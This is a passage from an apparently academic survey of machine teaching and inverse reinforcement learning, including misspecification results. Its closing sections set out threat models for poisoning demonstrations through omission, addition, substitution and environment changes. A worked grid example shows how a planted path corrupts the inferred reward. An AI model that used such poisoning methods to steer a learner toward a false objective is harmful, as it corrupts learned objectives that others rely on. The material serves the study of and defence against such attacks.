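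Lopes and Melo conclude that a class of learners can share a lesson if and only if all its members have the same optimal policy. The "if" part holds because the teacher can demonstrate that policy in every state. The "only if" part is wrong. Suppose two learners, A and B, see a demonstrator enter a good cell when it could have entered a bad one. Once in the good cell, A has to move left to stay there and B has to move right. Their optimal policies differ, but both have learned that the good cell is better, and each can work out how to stay in it. Lopes and Melo overlook this because they assume that learners are indifferent in any state the demonstration leaves out. An earlier theorem in the same paper uses nearly the same construction to show that one demonstration can lead to two policies.

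The algorithm that Lopes and Melo propose is still sensible. It works out each learner's optimal policy, shows the whole class the demonstrations that suit everyone, and gives the remaining demonstrations individually. They measured effort as the number of demonstrated state-action pairs divided by the number of states. In randomly generated MDPs, the algorithm reduced effort from 1.67 with individual teaching to 1.17. In a model of teaching people to brush their teeth, where some can't hold the brush and toothpaste at once, it reduced effort from 0.9 to 0.8. It didn't reduce effort when teaching addition to people with good and bad memories, or when the learners had very different discount factors. All the learners reached their best possible value, but when everyone was given the lesson designed for one learner, the others lost up to half of that value. These tests had at most 20 states,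 and the teacher knew every learner's model exactly.

### A learner that reports what it knows

A learner can also help by telling the teacher what it has already understood. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) studies this for a robot that learns from comparisons and has several teachers. In their example, a household robot learns to set the table. One person teaches it where the cutlery goes, another later corrects the position of the mug, and the first person, who missed the correction, comes back and teaches the mug's position again. Mirenzi and Admoni call the gap between what the learner believes and what the teacher thinks it believes "teacher-model drift".

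Teaching can be measured in bits. A comparison that rules out half of the remaining rewards conveys one bit, and one that rules out three quarters conveys two. A learner that chooses its own questions doesn't know the answers in advance, so it can expect at most one bit per question, while a teacher who knows the reward can often convey more. Drift is the number of bits the learner has absorbed but the teacher has missed. If the teacher's model of the learner is D bits behind, a comparison that seems to convey b bits is guaranteed to convey only at least b − D.

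In the six-cell grid, suppose someone has already taught the learner that w₀ ≤ 0, which rules out half of all weight directions. A teacher who doesn't know this might teach the same constraint again and convey nothing new. If the learner first states that it knows w₀ ≤ 0, the teacher can instead teach w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀, which rules out 88% of the remaining directions and conveys 3.1 bits.

Mirenzi and Admoni's learner makes such an "understanding statement" as a comparison, the same form the teacher uses. A simple version reports the half-space centred on the learner's average belief. Mirenzi and Admoni propose a version that uses second-order theory of mind (ToM-2), in which the learner models what the teacher believes about it. From the statements that fit its own beliefs, the learner picks the one that would rule out the most of the teacher's outdated estimate of those beliefs. In one two-dimensional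 example, where the teacher's estimate is two bits behind, the ToM-2 statement closes the whole gap and the average-belief statement closes only 0.68 bits of it.

In the simulations, four teachers took turns of two rounds each, with 10 to 30 reward features. To reach a set level of agreement with the true reward, a learner that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature. Teachers with perfect knowledge of the learner needed 0.8, and teachers who saw only their own lessons needed 1.1. ToM-2 statements reduced the 1.1 to 0.95, removing about half of the extra rounds caused by drift. Average-belief statements helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more.

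Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. Each person alternated with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final beliefs were closer to the true reward with ToM-2 statements than with no statements (by 0.30 standard deviations of the within-person difference) or with average-belief statements (by 0.24). These effects are small, and the final beliefs also reflect the co-teacher's half of the lessons. Counting only the improvement from participants' own rounds, ToM-2 statements were still better than no statements (by 0.24), but their advantage over average-belief statements was 0.07 and not statistically significant. Participants also completed blocks in which the robot chose the questions, but Mirenzi and Admoni don't analyse those blocks, so only the simulations support the claim that teachers do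 better than a questioning learner.

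## People as teachers and as learners

SCOT and its successors calculate what to demonstrate. People who teach by demonstration do not, but they act differently when they know someone is learning from them. A learner can use this difference if it is right about what the person is doing.

### Showing and doing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes doing a task from showing someone how to do it. A cook only making dinner works as efficiently as she can, but when teaching a novice, she makes sure the novice sees her wash her hands after touching raw chicken, to signal that raw meat must not touch the other food.

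Their model has three steps. Someone who is merely doing the task follows the softmax rule of Bayesian IRL, which gives each trajectory ξ a probability P_do(ξ|R) under a reward R. An observer who assumes that she is watching such a person applies Bayes' rule. If all rewards were equally likely beforehand, her belief is

P_obs(R|ξ) = P_do(ξ|R) / Σ_R′ P_do(ξ|R′).

A teacher then favours the trajectories that lead this observer to the right reward:

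P_show(ξ|R) = P_obs(R|ξ)^κ / Σ_ξ′ P_obs(R|ξ′)^κ.

At κ = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as κ grows she picks the most telling trajectory more and more reliably.

Ho and colleagues prove that showing a task differs from doing it, even in a grid with two rows and three columns. The agent starts in the bottom middle cell, and the goal is either the top left or the top right cell. If the goal is the top left, going left and then up is as quick as going up and then left, but going up first is also a sensible start towards the top right. In this example, someone doing the task makes a wrong move with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise chooses evenly among the good moves.

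| Path to the top left | Probability if that is the goal | Probability if the goal is top right | Observer's belief in top left | Teacher's choice, κ = 1 | Teacher's choice, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up | 0.405 | 0.010 | 0.98 | 49% | 69% |
| Up, then left | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.90 | 45% | 31% |

In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online to move around a grid with three possible goals, and analysed data from 59. They paid the "doing" group for reaching the right goal, and the "showing" group according to the performance of a partner who would see their moves without knowing the goal. For two of the goals, the model predicts that teachers will enter from a particular side. The showing group did so in 1.82 trials out of 3 on average, against 1.05 for the doing group. For the third goal the model predicts no difference, but the showing group took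 a swerving path more often (0.83 trials against 0.26). After seeing the data, Ho and colleagues suggested that swerving signals a direct approach to the goal.

The second experiment (60 people, 58 analysed) is closer to IRL. A grid contained orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2), which gives eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe. People in the showing group also earned the points that a learner would later collect on a different grid after watching them. Compared with people who were just doing the task, they visited more of the safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles more when they could have used white ones, and went back and forth more between safe tiles. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the other group.

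Ho and colleagues then gave the trajectories to maximum-likelihood IRL, which assumes that the trajectories come from someone simply doing the task. Its estimates were closer to the true weights with the showing trajectories than with the others. However, Ho and colleagues had restricted the weights of all non-goal tiles to zero or less. Without that restriction, a learner might have concluded that people went back and forth between tiles because they liked them. Extra steps on safe tiles also lost no points in this task, and both groups earned about the same number of points. In the six-cell grid, each step on white reduces the reward by 1, so every detour a teacher added to convey information would lower her total reward.

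### What people expect of a learner

People also teach with rewards and punishments, and their success depends on how the learner uses this feedback. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, had 791 people train simulated dogs. Each dog was on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end, and the teacher had to train it to walk towards the door from every tile. The dog started next to the door, so the teacher first had to lure it away.

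Most of the dogs used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, such a dog updates its estimate of the action's value to

(1 − η)Q(s, a) + η(r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)),

where η is the learning rate, set to 0.9 in the experiment. Other dogs just added up or averaged the rewards they had received for each action on each tile. Chuang and colleagues prove that an ideal teacher, who knows the learner and can give rewards of any size, needs the same expected number of steps for every learner in this family. In the dog task that number is 11. If people find some dogs easier to train than others, the reason should therefore lie in what people assume about learners.

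Each participant trained three dogs, with at most 40 steps per dog. Half the participants could see, before giving feedback, how it would change the dog's preferences.

| How the dog learns | Trained successfully, effect of feedback visible | Trained successfully, effect not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% |
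| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% |
| Adds up past rewards | 30% | 33% |
| Averages past rewards | 27% | 26% |

People did best with a dog that ignored the future and heavily weighted the latest feedback. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume a predictable learner that they can steer from one moment to the next. Seeing the effect of feedback in advance didn't change the success rate but slightly reduced the number of steps in successful training.

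The conclusion is plausible, but the theorem behind it doesn't quite fit the experiment, in which participants could only give rewards between −1 and 1. Suppose a participant gives a dog the full reward three times for going left and then wants to reverse the lesson. If the dog has γ = 0 and η = 0.9, a single punishment lowers the value of going left to about −0.8, but a dog that adds up its rewards needs more than three punishments. Some dogs were therefore harder to train whatever people assumed about them. Chuang and colleagues also excluded 203 dogs, 9% of the total, because participants had trained them in fewer than 11 steps, the average number the ideal teacher needs. Since this is an average, an ideal teacher would often finish sooner too. Counting these dogs would raise the overall success rate from about 35% to about 41%.

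### A learner that expects to be taught

If people choose their demonstrations to be informative, a learner can also draw conclusions from the demonstrations they didn't choose. Brown and Niekum built this idea into Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL), which looks for rewards that make the demonstrations look both optimal and informative. Its likelihood multiplies the usual softmax term by a second one:

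P(D|R) ∝ exp(−λ·gap(D, R)) · Π P(a|s, R).

The gap compares the demonstrations with what a good teacher of R would have shown. To compute it, BIO-IRL takes four steps for each candidate reward R:

1. Find the optimal policy for R and the inequalities that define its behavioural equivalence class.
2. Score the actual demonstrations by how closely the inequalities they supply match those of the class. Two inequalities score 1 if their half-spaces face the same way and 0 if they face opposite ways. The total is divided by the number of inequalities in the class.
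3. Run SCOT for R, keep as many of its demonstrations as the learner received, and score them in the same way.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two scores.

The parameter λ represents how much the learner trusts the teacher to be informative. At λ = 0, the second term disappears and BIO-IRL becomes ordinary Bayesian IRL.

Brown and Niekum's first example is a chain of orange, white and black states with two actions in each. The learner sees one trajectory, which several policies could have produced. Bayesian IRL gives all rewards behind those policies the same likelihood. BIO-IRL assumes that the teacher chose an informative trajectory. If black were better than everything else, such a teacher would have started at the left end and gone all the way to the right. The teacher didn't, so that reward gets a lower likelihood. Similar reasoning counts against the other candidates, and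 the highest likelihood goes to rewards under which orange and black are equally good and both better than white.

The six-cell grid shows how strong such an inference can be. The learner sees one demonstration, from the bottom middle, which gives the constraints w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ w₀. This demonstration is optimal under weights of both (−1, −4) and (−1, −1.5). For a teacher with (−1, −4), SCOT would have chosen the top right, which gives the whole class and scores 1. Compared with that class, one of the bottom-middle constraints is correct and the other is off by 23.5 degrees, so the demonstration scores 0.935, a gap of 0.065. For a teacher with (−1, −1.5), SCOT needs two demonstrations, one of which is the bottom middle, and the gap is zero if SCOT picks that one first.

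| λ | Likelihood of (−1, −1.5) relative to (−1, −4) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.9 |
| 100 | about 680 |

With a high λ, the learner becomes almost certain that the teacher dislikes grey only mildly, because a teacher with a strong dislike would have shown the detour. How certain it becomes depends partly on where SCOT happens to start. For the milder teacher, SCOT could equally well start with the top right, and the ratio at λ = 100 would then be only about 5.

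Brown and Niekum also tested BIO-IRL on a simulated ball-sorting task. A ball starts somewhere on a table, represented as a 6 × 6 grid, and has to go into one of four corner bins. The reward had five features, one for each bin and one for the table. Brown and Niekum drew 50 random rewards, used SCOT to generate demonstrations for each, and gave the demonstrations one at a time to Bayesian IRL and to BIO-IRL with λ = 100. BIO-IRL needed fewer demonstrations to reach a good policy. This was the best possible case for BIO-IRL, because the teacher used the algorithm that the learner assumed. Brown and Niekum didn't test it on demonstrations by people, or by a teacher who wasn't trying to be informative.

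### A game with one reward and two players

In BIO-IRL only the learner reasons about the other side, and in Ho and colleagues' model only the teacher does. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), both do. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward's parameters θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and observes what the human does. Even without instructions, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both. The shared reward also prevents a mistake that simple imitation can cause, in which a robot that sees a person wanting coffee starts wanting coffee for itself instead of getting it for the person.

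In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items of her choice, and the robot then makes 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Suppose all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips if θ is above ½ and two staples if it is below. A robot that expects this learns only which item she prefers, so it makes 90 of that item. If θ is 0.52, the total reward is 2 × 0.52 + 90 × 0.52 ≈ 47.8.

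If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51. She loses 0.04 on her own output but gains 3.2 on the robot's. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). Even if the robot anticipates this, its best response is still to make 50 of each, because the average θ in that range is ½, for which 50 of each is best.

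Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that demonstrating a task as an expert would do it alone is not always the best way to teach it, even if the learner expects an expert. In a navigation task with two areas of high reward, the expert's path went to the better one, so the robot learned little beyond that area's location. A path chosen to teach visited both areas and improved the robot's estimate of the reward. This implies that designers of IRL systems should expect users to break the assumption that demonstrations are optimal.

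Computing the best pair of policies for a cooperative game with private information is, in general, in a class of problems even harder than NP. Here θ is the only private information, so the robot's belief about θ sums up everything relevant in the history, and the problem reduces to planning for a single agent that can't observe the full state. The number of possible actions in the reduced problem is still exponential in the size of the reward space. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. The method also allows for humans who aren't perfectly rational. In the larger games that could then be solved, the human taught, the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, and the human obtained more value as a result.

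All of this assumes that the two sides agree on how to interpret each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the optimal pair of policies is the best a human and a robot can achieve if they coordinate perfectly beforehand, but a real robot can't assume such coordination.

### When the person was only doing the task

Suppose a person with weights of (−1, −4) walks to the exit from the bottom middle of the six-cell grid because she happened to be there. BIO-IRL with λ = 100 would favour the milder weights by as much as 680 to 1, so from the top right it would take the short cut and lose 1.31. Ordinary Bayesian IRL would remain uncertain, because 48% of the weight directions that fit the demonstration lead to the detour. An adversary could cause the same mistake without showing anything false.

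Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for a robot to treat a teacher as someone just doing the task, or to treat someone just doing the task as a teacher. They call a person "literal" if she is doing the task and "pedagogic" if she is teaching it. A literal robot expects a literal person, and a pedagogic robot expects a pedagogic one. In their example, a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on grass or pavement, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. After seeing someone walk on the pavement, a literal robot that started at even odds still gives a 1/3 chance that grass is allowed, while a pedagogic robot rules it out.

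Write U(H, R) for the payoff shared by a human H and a robot R, with subscript 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to the pedagogic human, so a pedagogic human does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one. With a literal robot, a pedagogic human does at least as well as a literal human. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so a literal human does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one. Therefore, on any task, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

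The proof is correct, but it doesn't settle which robot to build. A designer chooses the robot and not the human. The ranking shows that the literal robot has the better worst case. If a fraction p of users are pedagogic, however, the pedagogic robot does better on average whenever

p·[U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀)] > (1 − p)·[U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁)],

and the theorem says nothing about the sizes of the two differences.

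Milli and Dragan's stronger evidence comes from the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. They measured how often each robot's best guess was the true reward. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who had been asked to teach. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the pedagogic robot was expected to have an advantage with these people, as it clearly did with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

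Some people may not teach when asked to, but that alone can't account for the result with real people. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the showing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people were pedagogic, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in other, still unidentified ways that affect the literal robot less.

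Milli and Dragan tried giving the robot a better model of people, in which a person mixes literal and pedagogic actions. It predicted the demonstrations far better than either pure model, but the robot's inferences were no more accurate. They point out that a model can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring why they do it. In their numerical example, one model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but gives the true rewards a lower probability (0.125 against 0.148). This happens only because the robot's prior treats two rewards as equally likely when one of them accounts for two thirds of the data. With a correct prior, the better predictor would do just as well at inferring the rewards. The general point still holds, because a model can improve its predictions by capturing habits unrelated to the reward.

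Another option is to make the trust adjustable, as BIO-IRL does with λ. In the grid, λ = 1 barely changes the learner's conclusion, so the assumption does little harm if it is mistaken but also helps little if it is correct. Setting λ would require data on real teachers. Mirenzi and Admoni's understanding statements suggest another remedy, because a person who hears what the robot has concluded can correct it. However, they tested the statements only with people who were teaching.

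Milli and Dragan suggest building robots simple enough that people can easily teach them. The results of Chuang and colleagues lend this some support, as people had the most success with the learner whose reactions were easiest to predict. For now, the literal robot looks like the better default when nobody knows whether the user is teaching, but the empirical evidence comes from one data set of about 60 people and a grid with eight possible rewards.

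### Explaining a robot's objective to people

When a person has to predict what a robot will do, the person is the one inferring a reward. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a simulated self-driving car. A passenger can't tell whether the car is cautious or aggressive when the motorway is empty, but its priorities become much clearer if it cuts in front of another car to change lanes. The paper's algorithm therefore searches 21,216 traffic situations for those in which the car's optimal behaviour would most increase the passenger's belief in the true reward weights.

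Which examples to show depends on how people infer the reward. A single example was enough for a perfect IRL learner, because every other candidate reward led to a slightly different path. People can't make distinctions that fine, so Huang and colleagues modelled learners who keep a reward if its best path is close enough to the one they saw, and others who consider a reward less likely the more its best path differs from that one. They measured closeness by the reward earned, by the physical distance between the paths, or by whether both paths used the same strategy, such as merging behind the other car.

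Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and analysed the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched examples chosen under one of six models of the learner (the perfect learner and five approximate ones). In six new situations, they picked the car's path from four options and rated their confidence. A correct answer scored the confidence rating, and a wrong answer scored its negative. In the best model, the learner kept or discarded rewards by physical distance. People taught with that model's examples did significantly better than those who saw the perfect learner's example (p = 0.025). This p-value looks more convincing than it is, because Huang and colleagues picked the best model and tested it on the same data. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the perfect one.

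They also compared this method with letting people watch the car in eight random situations. They recruited 33 people for that condition and analysed data from 28. The chosen examples led to better scores, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.23). The number of examples made no difference to scores (a correlation of 0.03), but their variety did. People who had seen the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. They did worse in situations that called for merging behind than people who had seen no merging. An IRL learner would infer that the car's choice depends on the other vehicle's position. These people seem to have copied the behaviour into new situations instead of inferring the trade-off behind it.

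Huang and colleagues then required the algorithm to include an example of every strategy, and recruited another 63 people, of whom they analysed 53. Examples chosen using this rule and the best learner model beat random viewing (p = 0.049), though by their own account this result is significant only without a correction for multiple tests. Random examples that covered every strategy did not beat random viewing (p = 0.159). They report a marginal overall benefit of coverage (p = 0.07), but their test statistic (F = 1.82) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears. There is better evidence that one-sided examples do harm, because the number of helpful examples of a strategy correlated strongly with scores on it (r = 0.83).

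What a demonstration teaches people also depends on what they already expect of the robot. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) choose demonstrations by considering what the person thinks the robot would have done instead. In the six-cell grid, suppose a person believes that the robot's weights are (−1, −1.5) when they are really (−1, −4). She correctly expects it to go left from the bottom middle, so seeing it do so wouldn't change her mind. From the top right she expects it to take the short cut, so seeing it take the detour would show her that she has underestimated how much it avoids grey.

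## What counts as corrupted teaching, and what it does to the learned objective

A teacher with feature weights of (−1, −4) who starts in the top right of the six-cell grid walks round the grey cell. Suppose the learner instead receives a demonstration that goes straight through it. Taken at face value, this path implies w₁ ≥ 2.539w₀, which excludes the true weights. The learner can't tell from the path alone which of four quite different things went wrong.

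### Four origins of a false path

The teacher may have made random errors. These have no consistent direction, so the right choice can still be the most common one over many demonstrations. This helps a learner that weighs how often each action is demonstrated, such as Bayesian IRL with a moderate α, but not one that turns every demonstrated action into a hard constraint.

The teacher may have a systematic bias, such as a habit of hurrying whatever the ground is like. More demonstrations then only make the learner surer of the wrong answer. A bias in how the teacher discounts future rewards is harder to notice. Most IRL algorithms assume that people discount a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite extensive research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically. Suppose a teacher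 values a reward t steps ahead at 1/(1 + t) of its full value. She takes the detour whenever a grey cell is more than 1.9 times as bad as a white one, whereas someone with γ = 0.9 would take it only above 2.539. If her weights are (−1, −2), grey is twice as bad as white, so she takes the detour, and a learner that assumes γ = 0.9 overestimates her dislike of grey.

A learner can also misread a teacher who acted correctly. Suppose an obstruction had lengthened the detour from three white cells to seven. The threshold would then be 4.795, and the short cut would be the right choice for someone with weights of (−1, −4). A learner that knew about the obstruction would correctly infer w₁ ≥ 4.795w₀, but one with an outdated map would wrongly infer w₁ ≥ 2.539w₀. A learner can also be wrong about the teacher's options. If a robot takes the short cut and nobody stops it, Jeon and colleagues' formula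 implies w₁ ≥ 9.1w₀, but this doesn't follow if the only person watching couldn't reach the button. Freedman and colleagues, whose work Skalse and Abate cite, showed that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic.

Finally, an attacker may have planted the path to change what the learner infers. The attacker places errors where they do the most damage, so they won't necessarily average out.

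The distinction between a biased teacher and a misread one depends on the learner. If the learner's model included the woman's hyperbolic discounting, it would interpret her detour correctly. Skalse and Abate therefore treat both cases as misspecification, which means the learner has the wrong model of how a reward leads to behaviour.

### An honest teacher and a wrong model

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this mismatch with two functions. The function g maps the teacher's true reward R\* to her actual behaviour, and f is the learner's model of that process. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R\*). They ask when R_h is good enough even though f is wrong. Their weaker standard requires R_h to have the same optimal policies as R\*, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the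 same order.

They examine three models of the teacher. In the first, she acts optimally. In the second, she follows the softmax rule of Bayesian IRL. In the third, maximum causal entropy, she maximises her reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

| The learner's model of the teacher | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Acts optimally | none | none |
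| Softmax | any, if her most frequent actions in each state are exactly the best ones | only a wrong α |
| Maximum causal entropy | some, but with no simple description | only a wrong weight on the bonus |

The optimality model by definition takes the demonstrated actions to be exactly the optimal ones, so it follows almost directly that any departure from them changes the set of optimal policies the learner infers.

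The softmax result helps separate random error from bias. Suppose that in the top right, a teacher goes down 40% of the time, goes left into the grey cell 30% of the time, and bumps into each of the two walls 15% of the time. She is wrong 60% of the time, but a softmax learner with enough data can still infer that down is best. If a habit of hurrying swaps the frequencies of down and left, the learner infers that left is best, although the teacher's error rate rises only to 70%. The guarantee that the learner recovers her most frequent choice requires a reward that reproduces her frequencies in every state, and with only two weights there may not be one.

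None of the three models tolerates an error in the transitions or the discount factor. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. It shows that however small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at this distance as nearly orthogonal, though by their formula the angle between them is 60 degrees. In 2022, they had thought that a nearly correct discount factor would probably still give a similar ranking of policies.

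Reward shaping explains how a tiny error can have such a large effect. Let the potential Φ be 1,000 in one cell and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move doesn't change behaviour. If the discount factor is really 0.91, the additions no longer cancel, and each visit to that cell carries a net penalty of 10. Increasing Φ increases this penalty without limit. Two rewards can therefore explain the same behaviour equally well under one discount factor but differ greatly under another, and the inferred reward can't then be close to both. The same argument applies to errors in the transitions.

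Skalse and Abate also prove that for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to the worst possible error. Suppose two actions differ in return by 0.02 and α is 1. The teacher takes the better one 50.5% of the time. If the reward were reversed, she would take it 49.5% of the time, so misjudging her policy by one percentage point reverses the inferred preference. Such pairs of rewards are enough to prove the theorem, but they describe teachers who act almost at random, so the result is less worrying for a teacher with clear preferences.

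These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and restrictions on the reward can weaken them, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. The grid's reward has only two weights, which limits shaping. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.9, the threshold rises from 2.539 to 2.582. A learner that sees the detour from the top right then wrongly excludes the true weights only if the grey cell is between 2.539 and 2.582 times as bad as a white one. More expressive rewards, such as those of a neural network, lack this protection unless something else limits them.

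Better models of people can reduce the problem. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong behavioural model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate one reduced them. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour is much harder. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a learner that relies only on preferring the simplest combination of the two will always have degenerate solutions available.

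### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

Judging whether a learner is secure requires a threat model, which specifies the attacker. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives a complete threat model for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent observes rewards rather than inferring them.

The attacker in Rakhsha and colleagues' work wants a target policy to outperform every other policy by at least a margin ε, so that the agent has no ties to break. With six states and four actions, there are 4,095 other policies, but they prove that the attacker need only check the 18 that differ from the target in exactly one state. The attacker knows the environment's original rewards and transitions but not the agent's algorithm. It can change either the rewards or the transitions, and in an extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement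 Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), it can change both at once. The attacker tries to keep the total or the largest change small, because smaller changes are harder to detect.

An attack on IRL requires the same four choices. The goal might be a target policy, a target reward or as much policy loss as possible. A saboteur might accept any bad behaviour in the grid, while someone who profits from traffic through the grey cell specifically wants the short cut. The attacker may or may not know the map, the true reward, the honest demonstrations and the learner's algorithm. The budget is usually a share of the data. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) describes poisoning in general as an attacker controlling a fraction of the training data.

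The attacker's powers matter most for what the learner infers:

- Omission removes honest demonstrations and leaves the rest unchanged.
- Addition inserts false demonstrations among honest ones.
- Substitution replaces an honest demonstration with a false one, so that nothing contradicts the lie.
- Altering the environment leaves every demonstration honest but changes what it means, as the unrecorded obstruction did.

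Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker doesn't need to know the agent's algorithm, because the target policy is best by a clear margin and any competent agent will find it. In IRL, whether the attacker needs to know the learner's algorithm depends on how it can change the demonstrations. If it can only omit some, several rewards still fit the rest, and it has to predict which one the learner will choose. If it can substitute demonstrations, it can sometimes leave only rewards that lead to the target behaviour, and then it doesn't matter which one the learner chooses.

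### Poisoning as teaching with another target

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, treat an attack on training data as a machine teaching problem. The argument has four premises, which are easy to state for IRL:

1. The learner applies a fixed procedure to its data, ŵ = IRL(D).
2. Someone else can influence D and predict what the procedure will do with it.
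3. That person prefers some results to others.
4. Influencing D has a cost.

An honest teacher with these means solves Brown and Niekum's problem of minimising the cost of D subject to Loss(w\*, ŵ) ≤ ε. An attacker replaces the true reward w\* with a target w†, and usually measures the cost by how much the data change. This is still the two-level problem of Zhu and colleagues, and the mathematics does not depend on which of the two rewards the learner is supposed to have.

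The equivalence is useful because methods can carry over. Mei and Zhu study learners that minimise an error function, so small changes in the data shift the solution smoothly. They differentiate the conditions that define the solution to find how each change in the data would move it, then improve the attack step by step. They demonstrate this on linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines. Demonstrations are harder to adjust gradually because actions are discrete choices, such as left or down. *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) is a closer match to greedy set cover. It solves some hard attack problems with a greedy algorithm and proves guarantees for it.

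Optimal attacks are still hard to compute. According to the survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), finding the optimal training set remains an open problem in general, especially when no formula gives the learner's output directly. Most IRL algorithms have no such formula. Brown and Niekum suggest using machine teaching to study malicious demonstrations, but don't do so themselves.

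An attacker could use SCOT unchanged in the grid. If the true weights are (−1, −4), SCOT's two-path lesson for weights of (−1, −1.5) becomes an attack, even though only the path through the grey cell is false.

However, an attacker usually lacks some of the teacher's advantages, most importantly a learner that has no data yet. The least-squares learner described earlier fits a line through the origin, so a teacher can teach it a slope of 3 with the single point (1, 3). If the learner already has one honest point at (1, 2), an attacker who adds one point at x = 1 has to use (1, 4) to produce the same slope. With ten such honest points, the attacker has to use (1, 13), which is much more conspicuous.

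A teacher's demonstrations all come from one reward, so at least that reward fits them all, whereas an attacker's additions may contradict the honest data. A teacher can also test the learner and correct its mistakes openly, as several methods for teaching unobserved learners do, while an attacker may have to work without feedback. However, an attacker may need the learner to make only one wrong choice, while a teacher needs it to get every important choice right.

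### Corrupting the six-cell grid

The figures in this example come from direct calculation, not from a published experiment. The true weights are (−1, −4), γ is 0.9, and all losses are for an episode that starts in the top right. The last column assumes that a learner is equally likely to choose any direction that fits the data.

| What the learner sees | Weights left open | True weights included? | Directions open | Average loss |
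|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest top-right path | w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ | yes | 6.0% | 0 |
| Omission: only the honest bottom-middle path | w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0 | yes | 12.5% | 0.69 |
| Omission: only the honest bottom-left path | w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 0 | yes | 25% | 3.0 |
| Substitution: false top-right path, honest bottom-middle path | 2.539w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ w₀ | no | 6.5% | 1.31 |
| Addition: honest and false top-right paths | w₁ = 2.539w₀ ≤ 0 | no | 0% | 0.66, with ties broken evenly |

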